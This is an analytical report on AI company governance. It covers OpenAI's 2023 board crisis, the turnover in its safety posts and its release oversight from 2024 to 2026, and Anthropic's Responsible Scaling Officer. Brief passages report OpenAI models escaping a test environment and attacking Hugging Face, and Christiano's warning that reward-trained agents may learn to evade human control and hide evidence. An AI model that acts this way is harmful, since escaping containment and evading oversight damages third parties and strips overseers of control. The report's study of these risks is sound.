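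Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also relied on her for several other claims, including that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever didn't check it with him. He also wrote up the deployment safety board episode for the directors without speaking to Kwon, and in 2025 he still didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he hadn't changed his view of the episode.

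The directors had also talked to Murati, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns materially advanced concerns the board already had. Toner described a pattern that included Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Zilis testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any real communication with the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the release of GPT-4 in India as another of the board's red flags. Some of these were failures to inform the directors about products, so safety was part of the case against Altman, but no witness said the directors dismissed him to stop the release of a particular model.

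### The five days

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman from the board. Sutskever, who told Altman the news himself, had expected the employees not to feel strongly either way.

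Executives met the directors and told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

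On Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about this, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and at first didn't know that Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other staff.

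Meanwhile Murati was working to bring Altman back. Between early Sunday evening and Monday morning she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. She told him that the board had explained its reasons to her and was convinced he couldn't be chief executive. She also said that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the decision. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. When the directors issued a statement defending the dismissal, she told Nadella that she wasn't putting her name on it.

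In a letter on Monday 20 November, staff threatened to resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman unless the directors gave way. They complained about how the board had dismissed Altman and about the replacement of Murati. Murati's name came first, and more than 750 employees signed within days, according to Field. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), reports more than 700 signatures from a staff of about 770. By either count, more than nine in ten employees signed. Sutskever signed too, and Murati immediately texted a Microsoft executive that this was a sign the board was close to resigning. The same day, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

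Later that week the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever agreed to resign as directors, and D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft had no right to appoint directors, but Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for the board and objected to at least two. He described this input as suggestions.

### Altman's answer and Musk's interest

Altman denied being dishonest. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. He accepted that trust between him and the directors had broken down. Bret Taylor, who joined the board as part of the settlement and became its chairman, said Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined the board in August 2024, said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. Both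 men joined after the earlier board had lost confidence in Altman, so their experience as directors covers only his later conduct.

Musk had his own reasons to attack Altman. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and in 2023 he launched xAI, a competitor that is now part of his company SpaceX. His lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose for personal gain. He sought about $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, payable to the nonprofit, and the removal of both men. OpenAI called the case an attempt to damage a more successful rival. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) note in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that neither Musk nor Altman had come across as especially sympathetic.

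On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so the court didn't decide whether Altman had misled his directors or executives. Musk said he would appeal.

Other witnesses had interests too. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever also owns a large stake in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal fees. His evidence is somewhat more credible because he repeated his accusations against Altman but also supported OpenAI's argument that it had never made Musk any special promises. The text messages and the 2022 document are better evidence than anyone's memory because Murati wrote them before there was a lawsuit.

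### Why they backed his return

Murati and Sutskever need separate explanations, because Murati may never have wanted Altman dismissed. She testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). On this account, the directors used her criticism for a purpose she hadn't chosen. Fortune (2024) repeats a New York Times report that the board had partly "seized upon" her criticism to force Altman out. Sutskever had recommended and voted for the dismissal, so he did reverse himself when he backed Altman's return.

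#### Personal loyalty

Loyalty to Altman explains little of what Sutskever did. He had planned Altman's removal and written a memo against another co-founder. By October 2025 he hadn't spoken to Altman for at least ten months. He publicly said he was happy about Altman's return (e.g. Mollman, 2023), but he could just as well have been relieved that the crisis was over. If affection for Altman had been the main cause, he would probably have wavered before he signed the dismissal or told Altman about it, not after the staff revolted.

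Loyalty is a more plausible motive for Murati. She had become chief technology officer under Altman, and her behaviour resembles that of Kleinig's loyal opponent, who criticises in order to correct and stops short of rebellion. She gave Altman her complaints in writing, and after the board removed him she kept him informed of what the directors were saying. But she also gave the screenshots to Sutskever, who says the two had by then discussed removing Altman "for a long time". This is hard to reconcile with her having only wanted Altman to improve. No one, including Murati, has testified that she acted out of affection for him.

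#### Money

Sutskever testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. He didn't say what he thought it was worth in November 2023, because his lawyer told him not to answer. He said he hadn't been concerned about losing it, but the question was about the Saturday after the dismissal, when he was mostly offline. He signed the letter later, after the mass resignation had become a real threat, so his denial doesn't cover the moment when he changed sides.

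Other employees also had a lot to lose. One of them, Josh Achiam, testified that his stake was worth more than $50 million in 2026, but that figure reflects years of later growth, and few signatories can have held as much. Employees with shares had an obvious reason to want the company to survive under a leader whom investors trusted. They also had the offer of jobs at Microsoft, which made threatening to leave less risky than it normally would be. These incentives don't establish what the signatories were thinking. Over 90% of employees signed, and some probably did so because refusing would have been awkward.

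Financial motives are hard to separate from fear for the company, since a collapse would have destroyed both the shares and the work. Sutskever's opposition to the proposed merger with Anthropic offers a small clue. When a lawyer asked why he opposed it, he said only that he "just didn't want to".

#### The board's conduct

Both executives criticised how the directors had handled the dismissal. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. At the trial he said the directors had accepted legal advice that "wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Some of the evidence supports him. The memo suggested that the directors talk to several named people, and he didn't know whether anyone had done so. The board's public statement was too vague for staff to judge, and Nadella testified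 that he never got clarity about what the lack of candour had been.

But it isn't clear that this was why Sutskever changed his mind in 2023. He made these criticisms two years later, and he had written the memo and cast one of the four votes. His regret at the time could have been about the process or about the result. He hasn't withdrawn the substance of what he told the directors.

Toner's evidence makes this explanation less convincing for Murati. According to Toner, Murati said she would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and didn't see that she could help legitimize it. Toner said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor, and was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind". Toner isn't neutral, because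 she was defending a decision that had cost her a board seat. But Murati's own texts show that the board had taken her through its reasons by early Monday, so she knew more than an ordinary employee who had read only the announcement.

#### Fear of collapse

Both executives said they backed Altman's return because they feared OpenAI would collapse, and this reason fits the timing best. Sutskever said he backed the return after Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and most of the staff had threatened to leave. He testified, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and at a conference in June 2026 she said again that it would probably have done so if Altman hadn't come back. Her messages from the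 time are consistent with this. On the Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement that would bring the team together, because it was important not to lose researchers to Google or Musk.

The threat was credible, but Murati had helped make it so. She put her name at the top of the letter and didn't tell the staff how much of the board's case had come from her. If she had stood by the dismissal on Friday, perhaps fewer people would have signed. Sutskever's position on Monday was different because the revolt was already under way. Even a director who still wanted Altman gone could reasonably conclude that holding out would leave the nonprofit in control of an empty company, while Altman continued the same work at Microsoft without that board's oversight.

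What Sutskever said about his motives suggests loyalty to OpenAI rather than to its chief executive. He told the court that he had "put my life into it" and didn't want it destroyed. An officer who is loyal to the company can normally oppose its leader, just as Kleinig's subjects could be loyal to kingship and critical of their king. At OpenAI, opposing Altman came to conflict with loyalty to the company once nearly all the staff had tied its survival to him. The staff letter protected him from removal better than any rule in the nonprofit's constitution could have, and it gave people who cared about the company a strong reason to bring him back, whatever they thought of him.

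### Neither of them held a safety post

| Question | Ilya Sutskever | Mira Murati |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed them? | The founding group recruited him in 2015, with Musk's help | She became chief technology officer while Altman was chief executive |
| Who could remove them? | Altman as his manager, but only the other directors could take his board seat | Altman |
| What tie did they have to Altman? | A shared founding | A senior post held under him |
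| What did they know, and when? | He had doubted Altman's honesty for a year or more, with much of his evidence second-hand | She had objected to his management by September 2022, and knew of the safety board episode directly |
| What did they do? | He wrote to the independent directors, voted for dismissal, then signed the letter | She complained to Altman, had the model reviewed, supplied evidence, then worked for his return |
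| What became of them? | He lost his board seat and left in May 2024 | She was interim chief executive for about two days and left in September 2024 |

Sutskever came closer than Murati to holding a safety function. He helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, which researched the safety of future models and was disbanded shortly after he left. That role gave him no say over whether a current product was safe to release. His power over Altman came from his seat on the board, where he had to consider everything that mattered to OpenAI. Murati was responsible for the technology OpenAI was selling, so in most disputes about a release she would have been among the people a safety officer had to check.

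The case is limited as evidence about safety officers because keeping the company alive was part of both executives' jobs, and nobody could fairly accuse them of neglecting their role by giving weight to it. A dedicated safety officer might have had to set aside the company's survival, as Linda Keen set aside the shortage of medical isotopes when she kept the Chalk River reactor closed. It is unclear whether such an officer would have held firm against more than 700 colleagues. OpenAI had announced a preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, only three weeks before the dismissal, and it didn't set up a safety committee of directors until 2024.

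Murati and Sutskever both went much further in private than they were willing to go in front of the staff. Murati criticised Altman to his face and in writing, and she sent screenshots to a colleague. Sutskever put his accusations in a memo designed to disappear. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, their chance of acting, *r*, was high for a confidential warning and much lower for publicly standing by a dismissal.

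Personal ties also helped the directors learn how Altman dealt with his executives. Toner and McCauley mostly visited OpenAI for board meetings, and Sutskever said he hadn't interacted with either of them often in 2023. Without the two insiders, the directors would have known far less. But they came to depend on people who worked for Altman every day and would have to keep working with the staff after he had gone.

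## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026: safety posts that changed hands

Sutskever and Murati were senior executives with many responsibilities, but OpenAI also had people whose main job was safety. All the main safety posts have changed hands since the start of 2024, some more than once. OpenAI has moved its safety teams around too, and since July 2026 the people who test its models for danger have reported to a vice president who is also responsible for research.

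### Who led the safety teams

| Post | Holder | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Joint heads of Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 2023 to May 2024 | Both resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng, until 2024 | Left OpenAI in November 2024 |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke, 2024 to July 2026 | Left as OpenAI merged safety with research |
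| Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain, from July 2026 | Began as interim head |
| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry, 2023 to July 2024 | Moved to research on reasoning |
| Head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, 2024 to early 2025 | Moved to a team working on healthcare |
| Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro, from February 2026 | OpenAI and the Financial Times dispute whether his team still exists |

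Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team, reported to Altman. Leike resigned just after Sutskever did and wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the team's members into other research groups.

The safety systems team works on the safety of the models OpenAI releases. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, and his responsibilities as head included the tests for dangerous capabilities. The preparedness team specialises in those tests, so the two posts overlapped.

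The preparedness post was the least stable. After years in management, Candela left it to become, in his words, an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had helped prepare the new version of the company's safety rules and had moved to areas he was excited about. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a new head in December 2025. The following February, Altman announced that Scandinaro would join from Anthropic.

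In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. Jain therefore reports to Glaese, who presumably reports to Chen, whose main job is to produce better models.

Researchers are the first to find out what a new model can do, so a safety team under the same manager may hear about problems sooner. In the earlier arithmetic, the merger could raise *a*, the chance of learning of a problem. But it probably lowers *r*, the chance of acting on it, because Glaese is responsible for the pace of research and also judges the work of the person most likely to ask her to slow down.

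### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) passed on the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and later added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

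Both accounts describe senior staff who each look after one kind of risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts differ over whether specialists who are spread across several groups but share a boss still count as a team.

Constantin objected that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain has it, but Jain also runs the rest of safety, whereas a head of preparedness is responsible only for catastrophic risk. The spokesperson's quoted reply doesn't mention a head of preparedness. The work seems to have continued, but it's unclear whether anyone still has the job of judging it as a whole.

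### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks in May 2026. The company was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it used the existing thresholds to classify its Astra model in September. A decision passes through four groups of people.

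1. OpenAI's evaluators test the model in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. They judge whether it has reached the High threshold, where it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, or the Critical one, where it could open up new ways. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. The evaluators are employees who answer to Jain, and through her to Glaese.
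2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. As OpenAI describes it, the group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. Under the first version of the framework, from 2023, the company's leadership appointed the members and the chair. They are employees, so leadership can also reassign or dismiss them.
3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation. The directors of the for-profit company can dismiss the chief executive. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls that company, appoints its directors and can remove them.
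4. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members sit on the foundation's board, oversees the decision. The foundation's directors choose new directors themselves, and they decide who serves on the committee.

The jobs of everyone in the first two steps therefore depend on Altman or on someone who works for him. Altman can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The committee is the only one of these bodies whose members he can't simply reassign.

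Sources describe the committee's power differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls its role "oversight". O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, describes an authority to halt releases. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, told O'Brien that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, goes further and says the committee has the final say. A request is weaker than a veto on paper, but a chief executive who refused such a request would have to defend the refusal to the rest of the board, and perhaps to two states.

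The attorneys general of those states, California and Delaware, reached agreements with OpenAI in October 2025, before it changed its business structure. OpenAI promised that its decisions about safety and security would put those concerns ahead of financial ones. Under the California agreement, Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the for-profit board, though he may attend all the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. The agreement names only him and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, but they make those powers harder to take away quietly, and he would probably be awkward to replace.

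O'Brien also quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI. Calvin thought Kolter was a good choice and was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Staff matter because directors work part-time and would otherwise see mostly what OpenAI's employees show them, as Toner and McCauley did in 2023.

The committee is fairly independent of Altman by the usual standards. He was a member when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 and stepped down a few months later, leaving Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo. Three of these four had joined the board after Altman became chief executive, so the committee's co-option was 0.75 on the measure used by Coles and colleagues. But the fourth, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss Altman, and the other three arrived after a crisis that had made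 the board's relations with him public. A high score therefore means less here than at an ordinary company, where a chief executive can fill a board over many quiet years.

### What the committee is known to have done

Very little of the committee's work is public. In September 2024, after a 90-day review, it recommended stronger security measures, more openness about safety work and independent oversight by the board. OpenAI said it would follow the recommendations. A year later, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential.

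In summer 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's concern to the incident and to early signs that the model Astra might reach the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach it, and the company released Astra at about the same time.

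Someone at OpenAI was willing to stop expensive work for safety reasons, but it is not known whether the committee asked for the pause, approved it or merely heard about it. If the committee has the final say on releases, it must at least have allowed Astra's release. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents when Сизов wrote in September. Boards normally keep their work confidential, and companies have secrets to protect, but this makes it hard for outsiders to tell an active committee from a passive one.

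### Three people who joined, left or lost their jobs

#### Paul Christiano

Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. Until 2021 he had worked at OpenAI, where he helped invent a standard method of training language models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where the independent testing group METR began.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He argued that AI may soon do AI research without people, and that progress could then become extremely fast because each improvement would produce better AI researchers. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to evade human control and hide the evidence.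 He didn't think any company, including OpenAI, was on track to make this risk acceptable.

He joined anyway because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion". A developer can slow down, share evidence and help write common standards without waiting for a treaty. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. Nobody can yet judge the committee he joined by that standard.

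#### Three dismissed safety employees

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), a spokesperson said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

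The dismissed employees said they were given different reasons. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang, a programme manager, said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email.

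Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third advisory body. They wrote that an executive had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by people. He said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied leaking to the press.

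OpenAI replied the next day that the fired researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI has not published the evidence. Forlini notes that the company didn't tie the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Korbak and colleagues don't deny that two of them shared material with outsiders. They say it was part of the job, under rules that managers were still making up during the investigation. So the disagreement may be fairly narrow, over whether anyone with authority had approved what they shared. A company recovering from a security failure has good reason to be strict about that, but if the rules were unclear, it could have tightened them and warned people first. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's statements offer much evidence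 on whether OpenAI was punishing dissent.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but that didn't happen. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models from inside the company. The terms cover discussions with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest, which should make it easier to tell permitted conversations from forbidden ones.

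#### David Robinson

Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the trouble lies in the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and that AI developers need to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. He wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing products, then looking for problems and fixing them, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures.

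Robinson is a useful witness because he saw a dozen launches up close and wasn't defending himself against an accusation. But his job was to describe the risks of a launch, and other people decided whether to go ahead, so he may not have known everything they considered.

### Pressure or ordinary turnover

OpenAI grew very fast, rivals paid heavily for its staff, and people left every part of it, so it would be a mistake to read the whole list of departures as a purge. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a wave of exits before the planned public share sale, including the head of revenue's, alongside a "spate" of departures from safety and alignment. Robinson thought his three and a half years made him one of the longest-serving employees. Heidecke stayed for about five years, and Madry and Candela moved to other work inside the company. As far as is publicly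 known, Heidecke, Madry and Candela have not accused OpenAI of pushing them out.

Other departures came with complaints. Leike and Robinson both said that OpenAI was putting products ahead of care. Miles Brundage, who advised on whether the company was ready for very capable AI, left in October 2024, and his team closed. He wanted more freedom to publish, and Fortune (2024) quotes his warning about pressures towards "corner-cutting". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research about the risks faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. He acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned. These people chose to leave, so their accounts are better evidence of disagreement over priorities than of threats to their jobs.

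The dismissals are harder to classify. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment and was an ally of Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman five months earlier. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for comment, and that his complaint to the board about security had counted against him. Early in 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

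In each of these cases OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety. Aschenbrenner, the executive and the three employees dismissed in 2026 all disputed OpenAI's reasons. Several such cases look worse than one, but a company with valuable secrets will sometimes fire people for sharing them, and safety staff talk to outsiders more than most employees do. Only Aschenbrenner's case has an obvious link to a leadership conflict, and the main evidence for that link is the timing.

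The clearest sign of pressure was a rule about departing employees' shares, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone's account of a dismissal. In May 2024 Vox reported that employees who left could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. For some, those shares were worth a very large sum. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, and OpenAI dropped it. The rule applied to all staff, but it put the most pressure on people who left for reasons the public might want to hear.

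Even a justified firing can frighten colleagues if nobody explains it. Korbak and colleagues said this was already happening. They also mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing AI development, so many staff had been willing to disagree in public. But signing a petition with hundreds of others is much safer than objecting alone to a particular launch, as a safety officer may have to do.

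### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post on 8 October titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice applied to staff at all the leading developers and came in the same week as the open letter and the reports of Robinson's resignation.

Events at OpenAI give that advice some support. Safety employees there can test, write and recommend, but leadership can overrule and dismiss them. Good safety staff also make a company look more careful, which helps it recruit and reassure regulators whether or not it listens to its staff. And Robinson reached far more people with one essay than he could have with another launch report.

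When safety staff resign, the company loses the people most likely to object. Outsiders learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face incident because people inside OpenAI investigated it and worked with METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had more reason than most to tell their colleagues to quit, but instead urged them to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. Safety staff who leave months apart also put little pressure on the company, because it has time to replace each of them. The staff revolt of November 2023 worked because almost everyone threatened to leave at once.

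Christiano's decision doesn't really contradict Bengio's advice, because a director has more freedom to act than an employee. Altman can't dismiss him, his career doesn't depend on OpenAI, and his committee can at least ask for a release to be delayed. But he depends on staff for information, and if the most worried employees took Bengio's advice, fewer people would tell him when he should act.

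## Anthropic: a co-founder as Responsible Scaling Officer

Christiano doesn't depend on Altman for his career, which is a large part of the case for having him on a safety committee. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took nearly the opposite approach with its main safety post, Responsible Scaling Officer, which it gave to two of its own co-founders in turn. According to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the co-founders are seven people who quit OpenAI to start the company in January 2021. One of them is Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the officer has to check.

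The post of Responsible Scaling Officer comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to appointing such an officer, and later versions retained that commitment. The company has revised the policy eight times since then. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

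### What the officer decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer is a member of staff who is responsible for carrying out the policy. The duties include:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company implements the policy, and whether it has enough resources to do so
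- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken it
- deciding how to interpret it when the wording is unclear

The officer's most important power is approval, used mainly on Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues for example that the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that goes against what the developers intended) is low. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Amodei and the officer then make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any training or release plans that depend on it.

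The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have a part in this. The Trust's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the paperwork for its planned share sale, the Trust has the general power to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the board and the Trust do |
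|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | The chief executive and the officer | Both receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism afterwards |
| Approving a report that relies heavily on comparison with other developers | The board and the Trust, as well as the chief executive and the officer | Both must approve explicitly |
| Changing the policy | The chief executive and the officer propose, the board approves | The board consults the Trust |
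| Choosing external reviewers | Anthropic | The Trust must approve, and Anthropic consults the board |

The second row concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that releasing a dangerous model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The argument can be good, but people who want to release a model will find it easy to believe, so it makes sense to require a second opinion. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument has played a "major role" in a decision. The chief executive and the officer would presumably judge that first, and if they thought the role was minor, the board and the Trust would only hear about the decision afterwards.

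There is also no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The most natural reading is that both have to approve, which would give the officer a veto, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. But the veto would be weak if the chief executive could replace the officer.

### What protects the officer

Anthropic requires an external review of a Risk Report when the report covers models that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out a lot. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company, which Anthropic defines as a family tie, a romantic relationship or a shared living arrangement.

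The policy contains no such rule for the officer. A co-founder would fail the financial test, but so would almost any employee with shares, and an internal officer can't be as detached as an outside reviewer. The personal test leaves out friendship and years of working together, so two people who had founded a company together would pass it if they weren't relatives, partners or housemates. Anthropic may have kept the definition narrow because friendship is hard to prove and most people who know enough to review its work have friends there.

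The policy also doesn't set a fixed term for the officer, protect them from removal, or specify who appoints them and who can dismiss them. The officer is an employee, so the chief executive could presumably give the job to someone else. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to announce or explain a change.

Staff can raise a suspected breach anonymously, either with the officer or with an executive who doesn't report to the officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, and the board receives quarterly updates on the reports. A report about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one director.

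That last rule helps if the officer is the problem, but less so if the officer and the chief executive are allied, because the policy doesn't require the director to be independent. Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. A report to either of them alone would comply with the policy's wording.

None of these rules is designed for an officer who refuses to approve a model and wants to keep the job. The promise not to retaliate covers people who report breaches of the policy, and a chief executive who merely disagrees with the officer about a model's risk hasn't necessarily breached it.

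### Who has held the post

Sam McCandlish held the post first, while he was chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, replaced him when Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, according to a summary on the website AI Productivity. Kaplan may well still be the officer, but the current policy doesn't name one, and Lichtenberg's October 2026 list of the co-founders' jobs has Kaplan only as chief science officer and McCandlish as chief architect. It's odd that it is unclear who holds such a post.

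Both men have the same main ties to Amodei. They left OpenAI with him, founded Anthropic with him and own about as much of it as he does. Lichtenberg worked out the founders' holdings from the registration statement:

| Co-founder | Shares | Value at the spring 2026 funding price | Value if Anthropic is worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 million | $14.3 billion | $28.6 billion |
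| Dario Amodei | 240.6 million | $14.2 billion | $28.4 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 231.8 million | $13.7 billion | $27.4 billion |

The $2 trillion valuation comes from press reports of Wall Street estimates, not from Anthropic. The founders have promised to give most of their wealth away.

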